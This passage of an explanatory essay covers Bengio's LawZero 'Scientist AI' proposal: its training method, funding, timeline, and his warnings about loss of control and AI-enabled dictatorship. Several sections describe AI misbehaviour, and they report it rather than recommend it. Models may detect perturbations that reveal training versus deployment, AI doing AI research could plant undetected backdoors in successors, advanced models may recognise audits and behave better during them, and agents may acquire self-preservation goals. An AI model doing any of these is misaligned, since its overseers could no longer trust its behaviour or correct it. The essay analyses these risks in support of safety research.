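That problem is tiny compared with the Predictor's. Five variables can be arranged in 29,281 causal diagrams without loops, so a computer can go through every one and compare the network's answers with the exact posterior. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> diagrams, and nobody could check the Predictor's answers this way.

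The closest precedent for the Explainer is *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), by Edward Hu, Bengio and others. They treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as a latent variable, and trained a language model to sample many different chains of reasoning, each roughly in proportion to its probability, rather than produce only the single best one. "Amortizing" means doing the slow search during training so that finding an explanation afterwards is quick. *FlowRL* (2025) builds on this work, training reasoning models to match a whole distribution of rewards.

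Hu and his co-authors used a form of reinforcement learning, although Bengio once showed a roomful of specialists a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." The reward was a score that the language model calculated from text, and it did not depend on what happened in the world after anyone read the answer, so training an Explainer this way could be compatible with consequence-invariance. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to propose varied explanations, but not that it can judge which are true, because the scores came from an ordinary language model, which estimates how likely people are to write something.

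LawZero's own experiment addresses a different question, whether ordinary language models can detect changes to their activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it processes text. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues altered the activations for one sentence as a model read it, either by setting some to zero at random (dropout) or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered. The models had between 8 and 32 billion weights and often answered perfectly.

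In another test, the researchers showed each model a single sentence and asked whether they had interfered with it. Without interference, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings, most models said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise, though three models did worse. One model, Qwen3-32B, could to some extent tell dropout from noise without any examples, and its accuracy rose as the interference got stronger.

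Developers have used dropout during training but normally turn it off afterwards. A network that can detect it might be able to tell that it is in training, whatever the text is about. This matters because one worry about the safety theorem is that a Predictor could answer honestly in training and dishonestly after release. The obvious precaution is to avoid dropout, or to use it both in training and after release. The researchers asked the models directly about the interference, so the results don't show that a model would detect it unprompted or behave differently because of it. None of the models was a Scientist AI, so the study identifies a hazard for LawZero to avoid but does not test its proposal.

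### Testing whether the factual form works

The proposal would fail if the network did not learn the difference between "X is true" and "someone said X". Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this with pairs of sentences that differ in only one way. The table gives invented examples.

| What the pair tests | First statement | Second statement | What the Predictor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
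| Fact or report | The tea lowers blood pressure | A tea seller's website stated that the tea lowers blood pressure | Be able to give very different probabilities, such as 10% and 99% |
| Paraphrase | The tea lowers blood pressure | Drinking the tea reduces blood pressure | Give the same probability |
| Translation | The tea lowers blood pressure | Le thé fait baisser la tension artérielle | Give the same probability |
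| Contradiction | The tea lowers blood pressure | The tea does not lower blood pressure | Give probabilities that add up to 100% |
| Entailment | The tea lowers blood pressure by at least 5 points | The tea lowers blood pressure | Never give the first a higher probability |

Researchers can run these tests without knowing whether the tea works, so they could generate millions of pairs automatically. A network that failed many of them would clearly not be ready. But a network that has learned very little could easily pass all five by answering 99% to every report and 50% to every factual statement, so researchers would also have to test it on questions whose answers they know.

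Bengio and colleagues also propose testing the factual form on subjects where the training data contain almost nothing but reports. Bengio told Wiblin that a network could fail there by being underconfident, giving probabilities far from 0 and 100%. It could also give confident wrong answers if it generalized from physics, where published measurements are usually reliable.

A third suggestion is to read the Explainer's proposals. If it mostly explained people's remarks by pointing to other remarks, that would cast doubt on the assumption that facts make better explanations. All these checks, like the search for dangerous Predictors within loss bands, could begin with small models. Even bad results would be useful, since LawZero would have them before spending a lot of money.

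### Would it be as capable as ordinary models?

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be better than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power. In the paper, he and his co-authors make the more modest claim that the design loses no fundamental ability to predict text.

They argue for this by showing how to get a language model back out of the Predictor. For an unfinished text such as "The capital of France is", each possible next word has a matching statement, which is true if the real text continues with that word, whatever comes after it. A good Predictor would give each statement a probability, and those probabilities are what a language model produces. Contextualization adds labels to the data without removing anything, so the information needed is still there.

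The construction shows that a Predictor close enough to its target would contain at least as much knowledge about text as a language model. It doesn't show how much computing getting that close would take, and Bengio and colleagues say they have not tested whether present training methods can do it. Ordinary pretraining is very efficient because a network learns from every word of a sentence in one pass. The Predictor would also have to evaluate the sentence's claim and other explanations, and make the probabilities agree. Bengio doesn't expect the amount of computing to be significantly different, but confirming that would require training a Predictor.

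He argues that it could do better partly because it would use causal structure. Suppose a network learns that traffic is bad on days when people carry umbrellas. Rain causes both, so the rule works until the city hands out umbrellas as sunshades during a heatwave. The network will then predict jams that don't happen, while one that has learned that rain causes the jams will not. Mechanisms usually stay the same when surface patterns change, so Bengio says a model that uses causal structure can cope better with situations unlike its training data. He also expects it to reason better, because it would have to assign a probability to each step of an argument.

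This is a good reason to want causal knowledge, especially in a guardrail, which will face situations its designers never saw, but it is a weaker reason to expect Bengio's method to outcompete ordinary models. Ordinary models also have to learn something about rain to predict what people write about traffic, and Bengio agreed with Wiblin that they already represent internally what is true. The new objective would have to improve on that by enough to justify its extra work. A like-for-like comparison with pretraining also leaves out the reinforcement learning that companies add afterwards, and customers will compare a Scientist AI with the finished product.

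Wiblin asked Bengio why companies were not investing in the method if it produced more capable models. Bengio replied that they did not understand work he had not yet published, and that they were too absorbed in competing with one another. He said they could afford to try a different approach, but it would take people and attention away from small improvements to the current one. Wiblin added that a leading company that moved 20% of its staff to the idea would fall behind if the idea failed, whereas a company that was already losing might gamble on it. Bengio found that plausible but did not name a company that might do so.

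Competition explains why a company would not risk its business on Scientist AI, but it explains less well why none would try a small version, which might cost a few million dollars. Companies have also been able to read the mathematics since the summer. Their lack of interest is still only weak evidence against the idea, because research teams have many untested proposals to choose from and this one has not been demonstrated. A good result from a small model would make the proposal much harder to ignore.

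### The money

LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic ‘Scientist AI’ as a guardrail*. The magazine Be Giant reports $40 million, which is about the same if it means Canadian dollars. By April 2026 the total had reached about US$35 million. Bengio told Wiblin that month that he was negotiating with governments and expected to have hundreds of millions "pretty soon".

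On 16 September, Canada and Germany announced CAN$300 million (US$216 million) for Bengio's LawZero, as AFP reported in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero (2026) described the commitment as "up to" that amount, so it may receive less. The money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada through the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). In July, LawZero had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year.

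If all the money arrives, LawZero will have raised about US$250 million. That is plenty for training small models and fine-tuning larger ones. Bengio says training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions, and even if it took only $2 billion, LawZero would have an eighth of that. He calls hundreds of millions "peanuts" beside the budgets of the leading companies. He plans to spend the money on a proof of concept and use it to persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for the rest.

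### The time

THE Journal's *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero, at its launch in June 2025, planned to start with open-source models and then scale up through partnerships with governments or research institutions. Eighteen months later it has a theory and much more money, but no published demonstration. Bengio said in April that it needed to speed up the engineering "in the coming year or two". If the first products appear in 2027 as planned, LawZero would still have to convince someone to spend billions, then train and test the large model. It has given no date for that model or for the agentic version that would follow.

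Meanwhile, the companies' models are improving faster. In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR analysed figures that OpenAI published in November on how well its base models predict text, and calculated that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

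Some of this could help LawZero. Bengio points out that his method works with any network design, so LawZero can use improvements made by others, but only if it knows about them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. A nonprofit that relies on published methods and open models may therefore fall further behind as progress speeds up.

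METR also thinks that most of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI helping with the research. Bengio considers this one of the most dangerous uses of a system with hidden goals, because the system could plant undetected backdoors in its successors. He also most wants an honest AI for this work. Companies have already started using AI this way without one, so on this point the objection that Scientist AI will come too late is partly right today.

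Bengio aims to have something useful to offer whenever it is needed, which he calls an "anytime answer". An early guardrail might not meet the conditions of the theorem, but companies could add it to the monitors they have, and if it prevented harm, researchers would have more time for the ambitious version. This is the most convincing part of his timetable, because companies would not have to change how they train their agents. The guardrail would still have to catch an agent that may be much more capable than the open model LawZero started from.

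Wiblin offered an argument for spending the effort elsewhere. If simple fixes to present systems could cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would remove 40 percentage points of risk, and a perfect method could then remove only the remaining 10. Bengio replied that the world should do both, and that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable to him.

The perfect method is worth even less if it might arrive too late. If it had a one in five chance of being ready in time, it would lower the risk by an average of 2 points in Wiblin's example. That would still be an excellent return on a few hundred million dollars, given the stakes and how much the companies spend. So LawZero is still worth funding, but the objection is a very good reason not to rely on it. A full-scale Scientist AI needs a successful demonstration, then billions of dollars, then a long training run. At the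 present pace, it would probably arrive in time only if the companies slowed down or adopted the method themselves.

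## Why does Bengio still warn of disaster?

Bengio doesn't think the companies are doing either. During 2026 his warnings became more urgent, even as he grew more confident in his method. His remarks are mostly consistent when read in full and in order, though the headlines can make it look as if he kept changing his mind.

### His views by date

In 2019, Bengio told The New York Times that fears of an AI disaster were "ridiculous". When Wiblin reminded him of this in the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio thought he had meant the scenario in the Terminator films, including the time travel. But he admitted that he had been hiding behind a belief that the danger was very distant and that people would enjoy the benefits of AI long before it arrived. One of his students, David Krueger, had even pressed him with the arguments for worrying. ChatGPT's release ended his complacency, and by early 2023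 he was desperate.

In September 2025, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to a United Nations summary. He also warned that companies racing for dominance could bring humanity closer to extinction by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on 1 October in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

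Fortune's headline for that story put the risk of extinction "within 10 years", but Bengio's prediction was less definite. He expected major risks to start appearing in five to ten years, possibly sooner. He gave this warning in autumn 2025, when he had already spent about two months on the mathematics that made him more optimistic. Fortune republished a version of Quiroz-Gutierrez's story on 12 May 2026, four months after its optimistic interview with him, so a reader could easily have thought he had become pessimistic again.

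Bengio kept warning about AI's risks after expressing optimism in January. Shortly before an AI summit in India in February, he said in Transformer's *The ball is in policymakers' hands* that AI's abilities were still advancing much faster than ways of managing the risks. He gave the example of hacking, where language models' usefulness to attackers had grown far faster than defenders' ability to detect and block them.

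On 16 April, he told Wiblin that people using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was "probably even more likely" than loss of control.

In September, after the summer's incidents, the news agency AFP reported that Bengio thought humanity was "losing control" of AI. The words are his, but he was describing what the companies say. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) quotes him as saying there is "a reason that companies are saying" it. He clearly agreed, since he added that people like him had long expected this. He also said he was hopeful that the world could move towards democratic values and shared power. In his essay on the incidents a few days earlier, he had written that such behaviour was not inevitable, and that good governance and a different way of training could correct it.

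Bengio addressed the Security Council again on 23 September. He said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He was talking about the companies' solutions, and he thinks he has a convincing one himself.

On 8 October, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that he had "never been more confident" that there was a path to AI that stays under human control, but that governments were not on track to regulate in time and that LawZero and groups like it lacked time and people. The most recent warning came on 24 November, when CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* described him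 as worried that society isn't ready for what is coming.

### Whether it can be built and whether it will be used

Bengio is confident that people can build a powerful AI without hidden goals, but not that anyone will build it and use it in place of more dangerous systems before one of those systems causes a disaster. His letter therefore includes both optimism and a warning.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that without Scientist AI there is a 20% chance of loss of control. Suppose also that the method removes this risk completely if it works and the companies adopt it in time, and otherwise does nothing. If there is a 60% chance that it works, and a 10% chance that the companies would then adopt it in time, the risk falls by

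0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06

or 6%, which takes it from 20% to 18.8%. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Chance that the method works | Chance of timely adoption if it works | Cut in the risk | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 19.6% |
| 60% | 10% | 6% | 18.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 18.2% |
| 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 19.1% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 14.0% |

A researcher whose confidence in the method rose from 20% to 90% could fairly say it had risen by a big margin. But with a 10% chance of adoption, the danger would have fallen by only 1.4 percentage points, and most of that gain would disappear if the companies then sped up and halved the chance of adoption. The researcher would have good reason to be almost as frightened as before, despite being much more hopeful about the research.

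One company adopting the fix would not be enough. Suppose five companies contribute equally and independently to the 20% risk, so that each has about a 4.4% chance of losing control of its own AI. If one of them switches to a perfectly safe method, the total risk falls only to about 16%.

Bengio himself does not always separate the two questions. When Wiblin was surprised that he ranked dictatorship above loss of control, Bengio explained that he now saw a way to avoid loss of control. But a way to avoid it reduces the risk only to the extent that people are likely to use it. Under the 60% and 10% assumptions, finding one would change his ranking only if he had already thought the two dangers almost equally likely. Perhaps he had, or perhaps in April he thought adoption was much more likely than 10%. By September he was again treating AI agents that act on their own as the central threat.

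### What a working method leaves open

Bengio's guarantee is about what an AI does of its own accord. In the interview highlights that Wiblin published, Bengio says that somebody who wanted AIs to replace humanity could just remove the guardrail, or tell the AI to "fend for yourself", and that this would be equally dangerous. Removing the guardrail might not be difficult, because it is a rule in the scaffold's code that anyone with a copy of the whole system could delete.

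Bengio worries more about dictatorship than about a lone fanatic. A small group that controlled a superintelligent AI could use it to watch everyone, shape public opinion, find and kill opponents, and develop weapons that could destroy any country that disagreed. He thinks such a regime would be much harder to get rid of than the fascist regimes or the Soviet Union, because those governments didn't have this technology.

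An honest AI might even suit a dictator particularly well. Dictators often make mistakes because their subordinates are afraid to bring them bad news, but fear wouldn't affect a Predictor's answers. The guardrail wouldn't stop the dictator if his own staff wrote the definition of harm.

Another reason is competition, which Bengio compares to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth 10 points. They split it equally unless only one cuts corners on safety, in which case that company reaches the market first and takes all 10 points. Each company would lose 100 points in a disaster. The probability of a disaster is 1% if both are careful, 3% if one cuts corners and 5% if both do. The table shows one company's expected score.

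| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Company cuts corners | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

The company scores higher by cutting corners, whatever the rival does. So both cut corners and score 0, although each would have scored 4 if both had been careful.

If being careful no longer slowed a company down, the two companies would always split the market. A careful company would then score 4 against a careful rival and 2 against a reckless one, while a company that cut corners would score 2 and 0 against the same rivals. Being careful would be the better choice in both cases. This is why it matters so much whether a Scientist AI would be as capable as an ordinary model. Bengio says that demonstrating equal capability would also make it easier for governments to demand proof of safety. But if the method even moderately reduced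 speed or ability, the dilemma would remain, and somebody would have to enforce the rules.

### His remedies and the objections to them

Bengio told Goldman that his own organisation, LawZero, would face difficult decisions that were "not just technical", such as whom to work with, how to share its research, and how to keep the technology from becoming "a tool of domination". LawZero's board is supposed to keep those decisions in line with democratic values and human rights. Its chair is Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, and its other members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

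A board can refuse a partner or hold back a trained model, but it can't take back mathematics LawZero has already published. To prevent loss of control, LawZero also needs companies everywhere to adopt the method, but the more widely it shares the method, the less say it has over who uses it.

Bengio wants independent checks on AI companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he thinks third parties need to look more closely at the companies' safety methods, and he told Wiblin that a company should have to convince independent scientists that its system is safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. One of his own arguments implies that auditors who only test a model's behaviour may approve a dangerous one, because advanced models may be able to recognise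 a test and behave better during it. Auditors would also need to examine how the company trained the model, and a method with explicit training conditions could help with that.

His most ambitious proposal is a coalition of countries that would develop advanced AI together. In its simplest form, members would sign a treaty agreeing to build AI safely (using Scientist AI or another method with strong assurances), share the benefits, and not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. Bengio would start with democracies and eventually include the whole world. He thinks that if ten governments made decisions together, one bad government would do less damage than it could alone.

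Wiblin wasn't sure this would be safer than leaving AI to companies. The members might join forces to oppress everyone else, or one of them might seize control of the coalition. Their leaders might also turn on their own citizens, and they have armies, which companies don't yet have. Bengio replied that the treaty would have to be clear about its mission and each country's commitments, and conceded that there was no guarantee. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a government willing to seize control would presumably be willing to break a treaty.

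A coalition without the United States and China would also have to catch up with the leading companies. Wiblin thought that countries such as Canada, the UK and Australia would find it very hard to beat those companies with the same methods, but might have a chance with a different one. Bengio added that safety technology would give these countries something to bargain with. He quoted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who had said at Davos that countries are either at the table or on the menu.

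The two biggest powers would eventually have to agree to a treaty, and they do not trust each other. Bengio wants governments to pay for research on ways for each side to check whether the other is keeping it, such as changes to software or chips.

The Security Council meeting in September showed how far off a treaty is. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), and the United States rejected international controls. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". A week earlier, President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". More encouragingly, the British foreign secretary,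 Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when the UK leads the G20 next year.

In his October letter, Bengio recalled that the United States offered in 1946 to place the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He told the story to show what is at stake, but it is also a strong reason not to expect his treaty soon. Only one country had the bomb then, while several companies in at least two countries are now building advanced AI.

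Bengio's most urgent request to companies is not to use an untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI, which he called "the most crazy, dangerous bet". Companies usually object that if American companies hold back, China will build it first, and each American company says much the same about its American rivals. Bengio thinks neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, so it matters less who wins. Wiblin predicted that the companies would go ahead anyway, reassured that they had asked the AI to monitor itself and it had reported nothing wrong.

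By October, Bengio was also asking safety-minded staff to leave these companies. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and described an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which people concentrate on doing their own work as safely as they can. Bengio thinks safety work inside the companies does not do enough to slow the race and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model.

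Bengio acknowledged the main reason to stay, that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. This objection is stronger for him than for most critics of the companies, because LawZero plans to show the companies a working model and persuade them to scale it up. Wiblin already doubted that they would find the time to look at it, and the employees most likely to argue for it are the ones Bengio is asking to leave. Some of them would presumably join LawZero, which is hiring, so his request may still make sense if LawZero needs skilled engineers more than it needs supporters inside the companies.

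All of this depends on political pressure, and Bengio has found that hard to create. He told Wiblin that he had spoken to at least a dozen governments in the past year, and that their biggest mistake was imagining future AI as a slightly better version of today's. He can usually change someone's mind only after hours of nearly one-to-one conversation. He takes some hope from the start of the pandemic, when governments changed course quickly once people took the threat seriously. Wiblin worried that by the time the public was paying attention, there might be little time left before the big decisions.

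### How other people see the danger

The heads of the leading AI companies now give many of the same warnings as Bengio. At the Security Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all humanity. Borenstein and Peltz reported that Amodei asked countries to agree on common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Bengio thought their speeches were very similar to his own, but he complains that they say humanity has a choice while acting as though their companies had none.

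Goldman noted that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, also grew more worried after ChatGPT came out. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has long warned of an AI takeover. He published probability estimates in 2023, but Bengio now prefers not to give a figure.

Yann LeCun still disagrees with Bengio about AI risk. Goldman wrote in January that LeCun does not think today's AI systems pose catastrophic risks. Bengio could accept that statement as worded, since his worst fears are about much more capable systems.

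Wiblin is somewhere in between. His best guess is that the companies' present approach of correcting bad behaviour as they find it will more likely than not prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He doesn't find that reassuring, because he wants the odds to be at least 90%, and preferably 99%.

Unlike others who are alarmed, Bengio believes a technical solution is within reach. Two readers who commented under Wiblin's summary thought much would then depend on whether people adopted it and restrained other developers, though their comments were informal, not careful forecasts. Linch put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 1.5% in a hopeful case where people use a fully aligned, honest AI and hold back more dangerous approaches. By default, though, Linch expected that Scientist AI would not be competitive, so the dangerous systems would exist alongside it. MichaelDickens still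 expected a Scientist AI to lead to everyone's death, but thought it a better starting point than current methods, especially if a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI came first.

### Does motivated cognition affect Bengio too?

Bengio attributes other people's calm largely to psychology. In October, he wrote that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved, and had told himself that others would find a fix in time. He told Wiblin that reason alone is usually too weak to overcome such a feeling, and that it takes another emotion to do so. In his 2025 talk, he said "love, not fear" was the emotion that did this for him.

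Wiblin was uncomfortable with this way of explaining disagreement. People who dismiss the risks say safety researchers have read too much science fiction or want to believe their work is important, and he found that neither credible nor persuasive. He thought it better to respond to people's actual arguments. Bengio agreed. He said he had gone to people who thought AI would be fine, hoping one would reassure him, and none had.

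The same caution should apply to Bengio's confidence in his method. He has admitted that wanting to feel good about his work will bias him, and he may have a more personal reason to believe in the method. He was extremely anxious in 2023, and he says that deciding to do something about the problem saved him. If he lost faith in Scientist AI, some of that anxiety would probably return. He also has an organisation to fund and staff, and the head of such an organisation would say "we have a path but need time and people" whether or not the path was good.

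None of this is evidence that the method would fail. Bengio's pessimism about governments and companies is even slight evidence that his optimism about the method isn't just wishful thinking. Anyone has been able to check his proofs since the summer, and his hopes don't affect whether they are correct.

Bengio's motives matter more where he relies on judgement. In April, while explaining to 80,000 Hours how safe a superintelligence would need to be, he said his proposal was "99.999% basically", referring only to deceptive behaviour. The June safety paper contains no such figure, and its bound is the product of two quantities that nobody has measured in a real network. Bengio refuses to put a probability on catastrophe because there are no data to calculate one from, which is an equally good reason not to put 99.999% on his proposal.
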